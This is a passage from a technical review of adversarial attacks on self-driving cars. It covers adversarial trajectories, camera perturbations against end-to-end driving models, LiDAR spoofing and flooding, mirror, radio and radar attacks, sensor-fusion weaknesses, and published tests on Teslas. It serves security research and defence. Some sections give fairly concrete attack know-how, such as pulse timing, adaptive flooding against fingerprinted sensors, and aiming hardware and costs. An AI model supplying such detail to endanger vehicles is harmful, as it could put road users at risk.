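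### Attacks on prediction and planning

An attack can also work when perception makes no mistake. Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial trajectories, which are paths another car drives to mislead the target vehicle's prediction of where that car will go next. The attacker still solves an optimisation problem, but changes a car's path instead of an image, and is limited to paths a real car can follow.

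For example, suppose the attacker drives in the next lane with 0.9 metres between the side of the car and the lane line. The attacker drifts 0.3 metres towards the line in one second and then straightens up. A simple predictor that extends the latest motion predicts another 0.9 metres of drift over the next three seconds, which would put the attacker's car 0.3 metres over the line. The target car brakes for a lane change that does not happen. An attacker could also move in a way that makes a real lane change look unlikely. Learned predictors are more complicated, so the attacker needs a search to find movements that cause large prediction errors.

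Adding sensors doesn't expose such an attack, because camera, LiDAR and radar all measure the true position of the attacker's car. However, the attacker must drive close to the target, at some personal risk, and the effect ends when the attacker leaves.

Planners can also respond wrongly to objects that have been detected correctly. A planner keeps a margin around nearby objects and may not be able to distinguish which of them matter. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined how harmless objects beside the road can make a planner stop unnecessarily. The effect resembles that of an appearing attack, but the object is real. The usual harm would be a blocked road rather than a crash. Robotaxis are more exposed than driver-assistance systems because they have no driver who can see that the object is harmless and carry on.

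Excess caution can impair driving even when nobody attacks the car. Sahu and colleagues tested Interfuser, an end-to-end research system whose safety controller limits what the driving model may do. On an undisturbed route, it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time after covering 74 per cent of the distance. Such a car is easier for an attacker to stop because it already tends to stop unnecessarily. Loosening the controller would reduce this problem, but the controller may also protect the car against other attacks.

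There is much less research on prediction and planning than on perception. Of the 21 papers in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, 13 cover attacks on perception, seven cover attacks on end-to-end models and one covers an attack on prediction and planning. In that attack, poisoned training data makes a controller for congested traffic accelerate or brake at the wrong moment when triggered by a particular combination of speed and position. The taxonomy doesn't include the studies by Zhang's and Wan's groups, so it undercounts research on prediction and planning, though probably not by enough to change the comparison with perception.

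### Closed-loop tests of end-to-end models

Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end systems, Interfuser and the similar TransFuser, by having them drive in CARLA. The attacker could not query the systems or see their parameters, but could apply prepared distortions or compute attacks on surrogate models. The attacks changed only the camera images, while LiDAR and the other sensors worked normally.

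The three types of distortion were blur like the kind sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes meant to make a detector report ghost objects. Software added all of them to the simulated images, so the results don't show how hard it would be to produce them on a road.

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that completes the route scores 100 if it commits no infractions and 70 if its only infraction is running one red light. The table gives the scores for the stronger of two levels of ghost objects and the strongest of three levels of interference.

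| System | Distortion | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Blur | 100 | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| TransFuser | Ghost objects | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| TransFuser | Interference | 100 | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser | Blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser | Ghost objects | 74.2 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser | Interference | 74.2 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

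Both systems drove very badly under constant blur, even though their LiDAR still worked. TransFuser covered 65 per cent of the route, but its combined penalty factor fell to 0.0019. That takes at least nine infractions, even if all of them were collisions with pedestrians, which carry the heaviest penalty. Interfuser covered 9 per cent of the route and averaged five metres from the centre of its lane. These results are consistent with the earlier concern that a disturbance in one sensor can spread through a fused representation.

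The milder settings gave erratic results. Interference in every fourth frame left TransFuser with a perfect score, while interference in every eleventh frame cut it to 21.6. In three of its nine interference tests, Interfuser did better than it did without an attack, because it finished the route. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. Chance probably plays a part too. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and many scores are exact products of the penalty factors, which suggests that each setting was run only once. The 21.6, for instance, is 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, the result of three collisions with vehicles. The collapse under constant blur is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the milder settings may be mostly noise.

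The blur is also plainly visible, and nobody optimised it against a model. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a generative model to make changes meant to go unnoticed by people. Flow matching trains a model to turn random noise into realistic images by learning which direction to move at each point, and the version used here needs only one step. The attack converts a camera image into the generative model's compressed representation, slightly alters both that representation and the direction of the step, and converts the result back into an image. It repeats this to find the alterations that most disturb the target model's internal description of the scene, giving extra weight to the road.

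This is a grey-box attack. The attacker needs the gradients of the target's vision module, which has to be a Transformer (a widely used type of neural network), but doesn't need access to the part that plans the trajectory.

Zeng's group tested the attack on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, using ten routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark in CARLA. They replaced one camera image in every ten. SimLingo completed every route without the attack, but under attack it completed an average of 17.29 per cent of the distance. The group reports no overall driving score, but lists the failures and compares its method with others.

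| Attack | Route completed (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Average collisions | Car stuck (% of routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One gradient step | 42.3 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 70 |
| Projected gradient descent | 23.1 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 70 |
| Diffusion model | 5.1 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 70 |
| Colour changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flow matching | 17.3 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 60 |

The colour changes reduced route completion the most, but only by keeping the car from setting off. Flow matching let the car travel further but took it off the road far more often, which is more dangerous. The two plain gradient methods caused more collisions than flow matching but added visible noise. The generative model therefore mainly makes the attack harder to see, though it also causes more departures from the road.

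Hiding the changes has little benefit in this attack, because it alters images inside the car's data stream, where people are unlikely to see them. The attack is also slow, taking about 6.7 seconds to compute one altered image on a powerful graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 93 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues propose inserting a few altered frames at critical moments, or printing the pattern and attaching it to a billboard or traffic light. However, their experiments were digital, and printing and distance tend to destroy changes too small for a person to notice.

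The paper also describes the attack as transferring robustly between models, which would bring it close to a black-box attack. The measurements only partly support this. Images made for SimLingo misled TransFuser in 12.82 per cent of cases, and images made for TransFuser misled SimLingo in 46.68 per cent. Each trial used a single image, and the attack succeeded if the planned path would have caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane.

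Even the higher rate may not reflect much transfer. Six different methods all scored between 45 and 51 per cent in that direction. The colour changes scored higher when made for TransFuser (45 per cent) than when made for SimLingo itself (32 per cent by day and 25 per cent by night). These results would be strange if the attacks exploited a specific shared weakness. A simpler explanation is that SimLingo's planned path shifts under many kinds of disturbance. That would be a problem with SimLingo, but it would be little evidence of how well a carefully optimised attack transfers to an unknown car.

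### Whether a misread frame changes the drive

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined published attacks that hide objects from a detector and found that these failed to affect the vehicle as a whole. As Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise it, the main reason was that the attacks took no account of the vehicle's physical properties, such as how hard it can brake and accelerate, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit.

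A camera resolves a printed pattern on a stop sign most easily from 5 to 12 metres away, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would have started to brake long before that. An attack tuned to close views could therefore score very well in tests on photographs and never cause a car to run the sign.

Wang's group then added the missing knowledge to the design of an attack, which they called SysAdv, and its success rate rose by about 70 per cent. (The summary does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points.) The objection to the evidence is therefore sound, since success rates for single models can greatly overstate the danger to a car. But it offers less reassurance about future attacks, because attackers who study the vehicle can correct part of the fault.

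The taxonomy can't be used to estimate how often a model's error makes the vehicle fail, because its selection rules, described earlier, exclude attacks that had no such effect. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research on why some attacks fool the model without making the vehicle fail, and they consider this a gap worth filling. Most of the attacks they included ran in simulation. Nearly all treated the rest of the driving system as a black box, which suggests that keeping its source code secret offers little protection. But most needed full knowledge of the target model, which an outsider would rarely have.

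The classification itself also calls for some caution. At least two people classified each paper, and at first they disagreed most often about what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge largely determines whether an attack is realistic, but papers often don't state it, so the assessors had to infer it from the description of the method.

The objection applies more to some kinds of error than to others. The attack described earlier has to hide a stop sign for nearly five seconds, whereas the road patch put the car out of position in less than one. Attacks on timing avoid the problem in another way. SlowTrack, one of the attacks in the taxonomy, fills the image with false detections so that tracking takes too long. It caused crashes with a success rate of 95 per cent, but it requires the attacker to alter images inside the car.

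The effect of an attack also depends on the car's design. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, TransFuser lost 64 of its 100 points when blur was added to every eleventh frame, or roughly twice a second. Interfuser finished the same route under the same blur with a penalty equal to that for running one red light. Sahu and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to Interfuser's safety controller, which also made it too slow to finish the route when there was no interference.

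## Experiments on LiDAR, radar and camera hardware

The attacks in the previous section changed what a camera records or the image files it produces. An attacker can also interfere with a sensor's measurements by sending light or radio waves into it. Much of the research on these attacks concerns LiDAR, which robotaxis rely on to measure distances.

### How a false pulse becomes an object

LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, a method called time of flight:

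d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and t is the delay between sending and receiving. Dividing by two accounts for the light travelling there and back. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds therefore comes from a surface 0.3 × 200 / 2 = 30 metres away. The sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud.

If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away in the direction it is measuring. If a real reflection also arrives, most sensors keep the stronger of the two by default. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the false point by 1.5 metres, so faking a solid-looking obstacle takes many precisely timed pulses.

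Timing also limits where the false points can appear. An attacker 20 metres away who answers each pulse on receiving it can create points only at 20 metres or beyond, because the answer arrives no sooner than a reflection from the attacker's position would. To create a closer point, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire next, which is possible with older sensors because they fire in a fixed sequence.

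An attacker can use a laser to hide an object from LiDAR in two main ways. One is to create false echoes so close to the sensor that the software discards them as unreliable, so the real reflections they replaced are lost too. The other is to flood the sensor with pulses, which does not require predicting when it will fire. Each measurement then tends to pick up a false pulse with an arbitrary delay, and the points that should outline a pedestrian scatter across many distances.

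### From false obstacles to hidden ones

Yulong Cao's group used timed pulses in 2019 to make a false obstacle appear just in front of a LiDAR. According to *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022), this attack and a 2020 follow-up could add at most 200 points to the point cloud. The 2019 attack arranged the points so that a detector would report an obstacle. The follow-up copied the patterns of distant or partly hidden vehicles, which a detector has to recognise from few points.

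The 2022 experiments instead removed real objects from the LiDAR data by placing false echoes close to the sensor. Indoors, with the equipment 2.5 metres from a widely used older LiDAR, the attack removed everything in a 45-degree sector. Outdoors it worked at up to 10 metres, though less well at longer distances and in daylight. It also hid a pedestrian walking in front of a stationary car. Cao and colleagues then drove a car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h while a camera-based tracker aimed the laser. The attack removed at least 90 per cent of the cone's points 92.7 per cent of the time and all of them 83.6 per cent of the time, apparently counted by frame.

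To study the consequences, they simulated the attack on a car running Baidu's open driving system, Apollo, at up to 32 km/h. The car hit pedestrians and stationary vehicles even when the attack hid them for only 40 per cent of the drive. One reason is that an object takes up more of the sensor's view as the car approaches. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide fills less than two degrees at 20 metres but nearly seven at 5 metres. An attack that clears a five-degree sector would therefore stop hiding the pedestrian at about 7 metres. At 32 km/h, a car needs nearly 6 metres to stop even with hard braking, so a processing delay of 0.15 seconds would be enough to cause a collision. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the sector, which the real equipment did not always do with a moving car.

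### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints

Manufacturers have since added timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting to their LiDARs. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse fires, so an attacker can no longer predict it and place points precisely. Pulse fingerprinting typically sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and the sensor accepts only reflections with the matching gap. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) compare nine sensors in *Navigating Threats*. The three oldest, from 2016 and 2017, have no timing randomisation, but most of the newer ones do. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, so any protection against attackers is a side effect.

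Randomisation doesn't prevent flooding, because flooding requires no prediction. Fingerprinting works better, because a stray pulse rarely has a partner at the right gap. In an earlier experiment, flooding a fingerprinted sensor succeeded only 2.1 per cent of the time. But in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed that a modified flooding attack can overcome fingerprinting. The sensor has to tolerate small errors in the gap, so densely packed pulses sometimes match by accident. Sending these pulses continuously overheats and weakens the attacker's laser, so the group sent them only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In indoor tests on two fingerprinted sensors, this adaptive flooding removed 96 and 100 per cent of the points in the target area, compared with at most about 20 per cent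 for ordinary flooding.

A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but it would need more laser energy for each measurement, and eye safety limits how much a sensor may emit.

### Attacking a LiDAR at 60 km/h

The main difficulty in attacking the LiDAR on a moving car is aiming the laser. At 100 metres, an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. The LiDAR is also so small in an ordinary camera image that a model trained to detect it failed at 10 metres. Sato and colleagues located it with an infrared camera, which records the LiDAR's own laser light as a bright spot, whatever the model of LiDAR. In stationary indoor tests, this method found three different sensors in at least 90 per cent of trials at up to 20 metres. Software then follows the spot from frame to frame while a motor turns the attacker's laser towards it, and a wide beam compensates for small errors.

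The group tested this system on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the equipment, and the measurements began when it was 70 metres from the pedestrian. The group did four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. They used ordinary flooding against a Livox Horizon, which has randomised timing, and adaptive flooding against a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows the percentage of individual measurements at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures without an attack are not broken down by speed.

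| Distance to pedestrian (m) | Livox, no attack | Livox, flooding | Hesai, no attack | Hesai, adaptive flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

Flooding hid the pedestrian from the Livox sensor almost completely until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

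The Hesai results are less alarming. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. A car travelling at 60 km/h that starts braking 30 metres from the pedestrian must slow at 4.6 m/s² to stop in time, which is firm braking but well within its ability. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker result to attack equipment that sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light, and they expect improvements to correct this. Fingerprinting therefore gave some protection in this test, but may give less against a better-equipped attacker.

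In a test at 60 km/h, the group also created a false wall in the data from an older Velodyne sensor with fixed timing. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away.

A person drove in all these runs, so the results show what a detector would have reported, not how a car would have reacted. To test the reaction, the group used a small development vehicle with an older Velodyne sensor, running the open-source driving system Autoware. They tested it at night on a private road, at much lower speeds than in the earlier runs. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under flooding, it accelerated to at most 5 km/h and drove into the inflatable car. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

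The group did not test a self-driving car at 60 km/h, so the claim that one would hit the pedestrian depends on combining the two sets of tests. The claim is plausible for a vehicle that relies on a similar LiDAR, but less certain for a commercial robotaxi, which has more sensors. Sato and colleagues concede that companies such as Waymo may also have their own countermeasures. The aiming system assumes a flat, straight road and a known sensor height. Sato and colleagues report that the device cost about $2,300, plus around $10,000 for general laboratory equipment, and that building it takes considerable engineering effort. They informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight autonomous driving companies of their results, and one car manufacturer asked them to delay publication while it investigated.

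### Interference, mirrors and tape

LiDARs can be attacked with radio waves as well as lasers. The wires and circuits inside the sensor can act as unintended antennas, so radio waves can disturb the electrical signals that represent returning light. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, tested this kind of electromagnetic interference on five LiDAR models from 30 centimetres away. It removed all the points on two models and some on the other three. It also shut down two older models by disturbing the parts that monitor the sensor for faults. A sensor that shuts down stays off until somebody restarts it, even if the car has driven away from the attacker.

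In a further test on an older sensor with predictable timing, the interference added more than 16,000 false points, compared with about 3,000 in earlier laser attacks on the same model. The difference arises mainly because radio waves can affect nearly all of the sensor's field of view, while a laser affects only part of it.

But the attacker has to be very close. The shutdown worked at 30 to 50 centimetres, so the attacker would have to reach towards the car, for example while it waits at a red light. A car could also be programmed to notice that a sensor had shut down. Hiding another car worked at up to 5.5 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.4 seconds.

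Jin and colleagues ran their moving tests below 10 km/h and tried to hide the car carrying the equipment. They succeeded in 436 of 500 frames (87 per cent) when the two cars drove close together, and in 167 of 200 frames (84 per cent) when the target car turned past a stationary attacker within four metres. An attacker who follows the target could keep up the interference, but hiding a car behind the target is less dangerous than hiding one in front of it.

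Mirrors need no electronics at all. If a mirror reflects a laser pulse away from an object, the object's points disappear. A mirror can also direct the pulse onto another surface, from which the light returns to the sensor by the same path. The sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the mirror, at a distance of:

d = distance from LiDAR to mirror + distance from mirror to surface

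For example, if the mirror is 6 metres away and reflects a wall 5 metres from it, the LiDAR records a surface 11 metres away in the direction of the mirror. Randomised timing and fingerprinting are unlikely to expose this false surface, because the light came from the sensor itself.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to hide a real object from a car's LiDAR and to create a false one. A mirror placed between a stationary car and a traffic cone four metres away removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle they tried. However, the mirror was an obstacle in front of the car, and a camera might have detected it. In the false-object test, a Kia Soul running Autoware drove itself towards a turn at 8 km/h. Its detector classified the false object as a vehicle with up to 74 per cent confidence, and the car stopped. With some mirror positions, the false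 object appeared only at close range, and the car stopped abruptly.

Yahia and colleagues also simulated a second car following the first. In the three arrangements they list, the second car crashed into the first when the first braked for the false object. The second car used a simple rule for keeping its distance, so the simulation shows that such a crash is possible but not how likely it is.

The LiDAR attack in *Perspective-Shift Attacks* (2026), which uses tape over the sensor, is also simple, but the attacker has to reach the car beforehand. An attacker can instead leave a mirror beside the road, where it may affect any passing vehicle with LiDAR. Lasers and radio interference need more equipment but let the attacker choose the vehicle and the moment.

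### Radar and the electronics of cameras

Most automotive radars transmit a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily, and compare each echo with the wave they are sending. An echo from an object 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, the radar is by then transmitting at a frequency 2 megahertz higher. The radar calculates the distance from this difference, and the relative speed from small changes between successive sweeps. A false signal that follows the same sweep with a different delay therefore appears as an object at another distance.

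The attacker has to know the radar's sweep pattern, and most earlier experiments assumed this knowledge. In *MadRadar* (2024), Hunt, Angell and colleagues presented a black-box attack that estimates the pattern from the radar's live transmissions. It can add false objects, hide real ones or change where they appear to be. The group demonstrated it with a prototype built on programmable radio equipment, which shows that the attack is feasible but not how often it would succeed against production cars in traffic.

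Many cameras are vulnerable to flickering light because they have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another. If it takes 20 milliseconds to record the full image and a lamp is on only for the first 10, the upper half comes out brighter than the lower half. Faster flickering produces narrower stripes, while a person sees only the average brightness. GhostStripe, mentioned in the previous section, uses this effect on traffic signs. As in LiDAR spoofing, the attacker must get the timing right, because the stripes drift across the sign from frame to frame unless the light flickers in sync with the camera's frames.

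Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt image data as it travels from the camera's sensor chip to the processor. Sahu and colleagues imitated such interference in simulation.

### Whether several sensors protect the car

Companies combine sensors on the assumption that at least one will provide reliable information at any given time, which Guesmi and Shafique describe as the core assumption of sensor fusion. But even if it holds, the car benefits only if the fusion software uses the reliable sensor.

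Cao and colleagues tested three models that combine camera and LiDAR data. They took recorded road scenes with 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles that a LiDAR-based detector had recognised with high confidence. They then removed each target's LiDAR points and left the camera images unchanged. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model detected.

| Fusion model | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, points removed | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, points removed |
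|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73 | 4 | 72 | 6 |
| AVOD | 80 | 3 | 82 | 8 |
| Autoware | 63 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

All three models failed almost completely, even though the targets were still in the camera images. Frustum-ConvNet finds a possible object in the image but needs the LiDAR points to place it in three dimensions. AVOD combines features from both sensors before it detects anything. Autoware confirms an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so an attacker can hide an object by removing it from either sensor's data.

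A system that accepts a detection from either the camera or the LiDAR resists attacks that hide objects better than one that requires both to agree, but it is more vulnerable to attacks that create false objects. Suppose each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. A system that requires agreement misses about 10 per cent, while one that accepts either sensor misses only 0.25 per cent. If an attack removes every pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the system that requires agreement misses all of them, and the other misses 5 per cent. However, the system that accepts either sensor also brakes for every false wall that an attacker creates in the LiDAR data.

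Fusion helps more when an attack only makes the data less accurate. Jin and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 centimetres to recorded LiDAR distances, to imitate the milder effect of their interference. All five detection models they tested kept more than 92 per cent of their original accuracy, and those that also used a camera generally did better than those that used LiDAR alone. The least robust of the three fusion models was the one that combined the sensors' separate detections at the end. Late fusion makes it easier to cross-check the sensors, but this protects the car only if the software responds sensibly when they disagree.

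Fusion can also expose a false object that only one sensor detects. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at the place where a mirror-induced vehicle appeared in the LiDAR data, and the image showed nothing warmer or cooler than the surroundings. Some cars on sale, however, have no LiDAR to check whether an object seen by the camera is only a projected image. Slowing down when sensor readings conflict is safer than ignoring either sensor, but an attacker can exploit that response to obstruct traffic.

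Extra LiDARs provide less protection than one might expect. Sato and colleagues point out that an attacker could aim a separate device at each one. They also expect only one LiDAR to scan any given area, because overlapping sensors interfere with each other, so an attacker may need to blind only that one.

Some attacks mislead different kinds of sensor at once. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed an object that both sensors would fail to detect. An object's shape determines its outline and shading in a camera image and where it reflects laser pulses. A computer can therefore search for a shape that lowers the detection scores from both sensors, using the kind of optimisation described earlier for printed patterns. The group 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR. In simulation, a car running an open driving system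 crashed into it. The simulated car was not a commercial model, but the experiment contradicts the assumption that an attacker can mislead only one kind of sensor at a time. Radar would help detect a metal object, but it may barely detect a plastic one.

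## Tests on cars sold to the public and records from the road

Most vehicles in the experiments so far were simulated or ran open research software. Manufacturers keep the software in the cars they sell secret, so outside testers can usually observe only what a car displays and how it moves. The first well-known tests, published in 2019 and 2020, showed that an attack could work on a particular car. When researchers later compared several cars, most of the attacks they tried failed.

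### Stickers that passed for a lane line

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* identifies the car as a Model S 75. The researchers had already broken into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, so they could feed it their own images and read its neural network's output. They still had to treat the network itself as a black box.

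Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane line from Tesla's lane-recognition network. In digital images, heavy noise over the line removed it from the network's output, while lighter noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but the lab expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. The lab concluded that the network recognised lanes robustly in good conditions, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

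A network that accepts incomplete lines may also accept marks that aren't lines, so the team then tried to create a lane by putting a few small stickers on the road at a junction. With Autosteer (the lane-keeping function) switched on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The team demonstrated this at one junction and gave no success rate. They also found that the car steered only by the lanes its cameras detected. A car that recognised the lane across the junction as an oncoming one could have ignored the stickers.

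Another of their experiments shows how attackers can overcome the loss of detail when a camera captures a digital image. The car switched on its wipers when a network detected rain in a camera image. The team searched through altered digital images and raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, but could not reproduce such fine changes in front of the real camera. They instead showed candidate images to the camera on a screen and used the network's scores to guide the search. The resulting image started the wipers on a dry windscreen. The effect was harmless, but the method optimises a pattern under real optical conditions without gradients. It requires the car's internal scores, which the researchers could read only because they had hacked the car.

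Tesla replied that drivers would not face a television in front of the windscreen. It said the lane attack was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla refused the team a bug bounty but praised its effort and skill. In its reply, Tesla didn't dispute that the car made the error, but relied on the driver noticing in time. The driver may have little time to do so, since the car in the earlier example left its lane within a second.

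### A 35 mph sign read as 85

In 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which both read speed limits with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. McAfee's researchers began with stickers designed to mislead their own webcam-based classifier, and these worked on the Teslas almost immediately. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers to find out when the effect would stop. A single small piece of tape still made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

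Misleading the webcam classifier had taken four stickers in particular places, so in this case the product was easier to mislead than the laboratory model. The final alteration also required no optimisation. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have found it by trial and error, although McAfee's team started from a computed attack.

When the driver double-tapped a lever, cruise control on these Teslas could set the car's speed to the misread limit. In the demonstration, the car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which is more than McAfee's account describes. If the car had reached 85 mph, its hard-braking distance would have grown from about 17 metres to more than 100. McAfee found the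 effect only in the first version of this cruise control function.

McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Mobileye argued that a person would also read the altered sign as 85, and did not regard the trick as an attack. It added that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, and that autonomous cars would also use other data such as maps. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. That doesn't settle the dispute with Mobileye, because someone who overlooked the tape could have read either number, and McAfee reports no test of what drivers read.

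In what McAfee calls very limited testing, the attack did not mislead a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. Tesla had by then stopped using Mobileye cameras, and its newest models did not appear to recognise speed limit signs. The result on older cars is therefore little evidence about cars sold today, though many of the older cars were still on the road in 2020. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

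### Images that last less than half a second

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) tested advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with "phantoms", images of objects that had no depth. The tests used a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and the Mobileye 630, a device that displays warnings and speed limits to the driver. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. Projected signs made the Mobileye 630 report false speed limits. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* adds that projected lane lines made the Tesla steer towards oncoming traffic.

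Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a *Wired* article, reports that showing the images for 0.42 seconds was enough to mislead the Tesla reliably, and that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. The group's own summary gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla too. A car at 50 km/h travels about six metres in 0.42 seconds. The projections worked at night, when they were bright enough to see, and the billboard was a television-sized screen on a small road.

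This Tesla also had radar, which should have detected nothing solid where the pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues believe the car's policy was to brake, as a precaution, for anything the camera detected, even if no other sensor confirmed it. Nassi expects requiring a second sensor to confirm each object would cause some accidents, which is the trade-off described in the previous section.

Mobileye told the researchers that its device had detected an image of a road sign and had correctly accepted it. Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to activate an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers answered that this had not affected the car's braking for the pedestrian or its steering towards oncoming traffic, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of the paper at that stage. When they later reported the billboard tests,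 Tesla repeated that Autopilot was only for fully attentive drivers. Mirsky replied that people do not pay full attention while using it.

Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected that the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because LiDAR measures distance and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard. This objection is convincing for the pedestrian, provided that the fusion software gives the LiDAR enough weight, but less convincing for the stop sign. A billboard is a solid object that LiDAR will detect, so the software can use the LiDAR data to reject the sign only if it checks whether the surface has the size and shape of a sign. The group did not test a car with LiDAR, so neither side had measurements of how such a car would respond.

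The early demonstrations that worked best on the road all added something false or changed what a sign appeared to say. The attempt to hide a real lane line without alerting the driver failed. Three sets of tests on a few cars could not show whether this pattern was a coincidence, but later measurements on traffic signs suggest it may not have been.

### Three published attacks on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), written for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested whether published attacks on traffic signs work on commercial cars in general. Two earlier academic studies had included a commercial car, but each used only one model and tried each attack once. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, all from this list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda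 CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. An agreement with the manufacturers prevents them from saying which result belongs to which car.

The group chose the three hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on models other than the one used to design them. RP₂ came from Eykholt's group, which made the stop-sign stickers described earlier. The other two, SIB and FTE, date from 2019 and 2022. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and consulted the teams. On the models the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt versions of RP₂ and FTE performed almost as well as the originals, and SIB performed better. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later test results.

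For each attack and sign, the group computed one pattern on YOLOv5 and one on Faster R-CNN, two widely used families of detector. This gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. Car C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised both kinds, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs. That made five pairs of car and sign, each with six patterns, for a total of 30 combinations.

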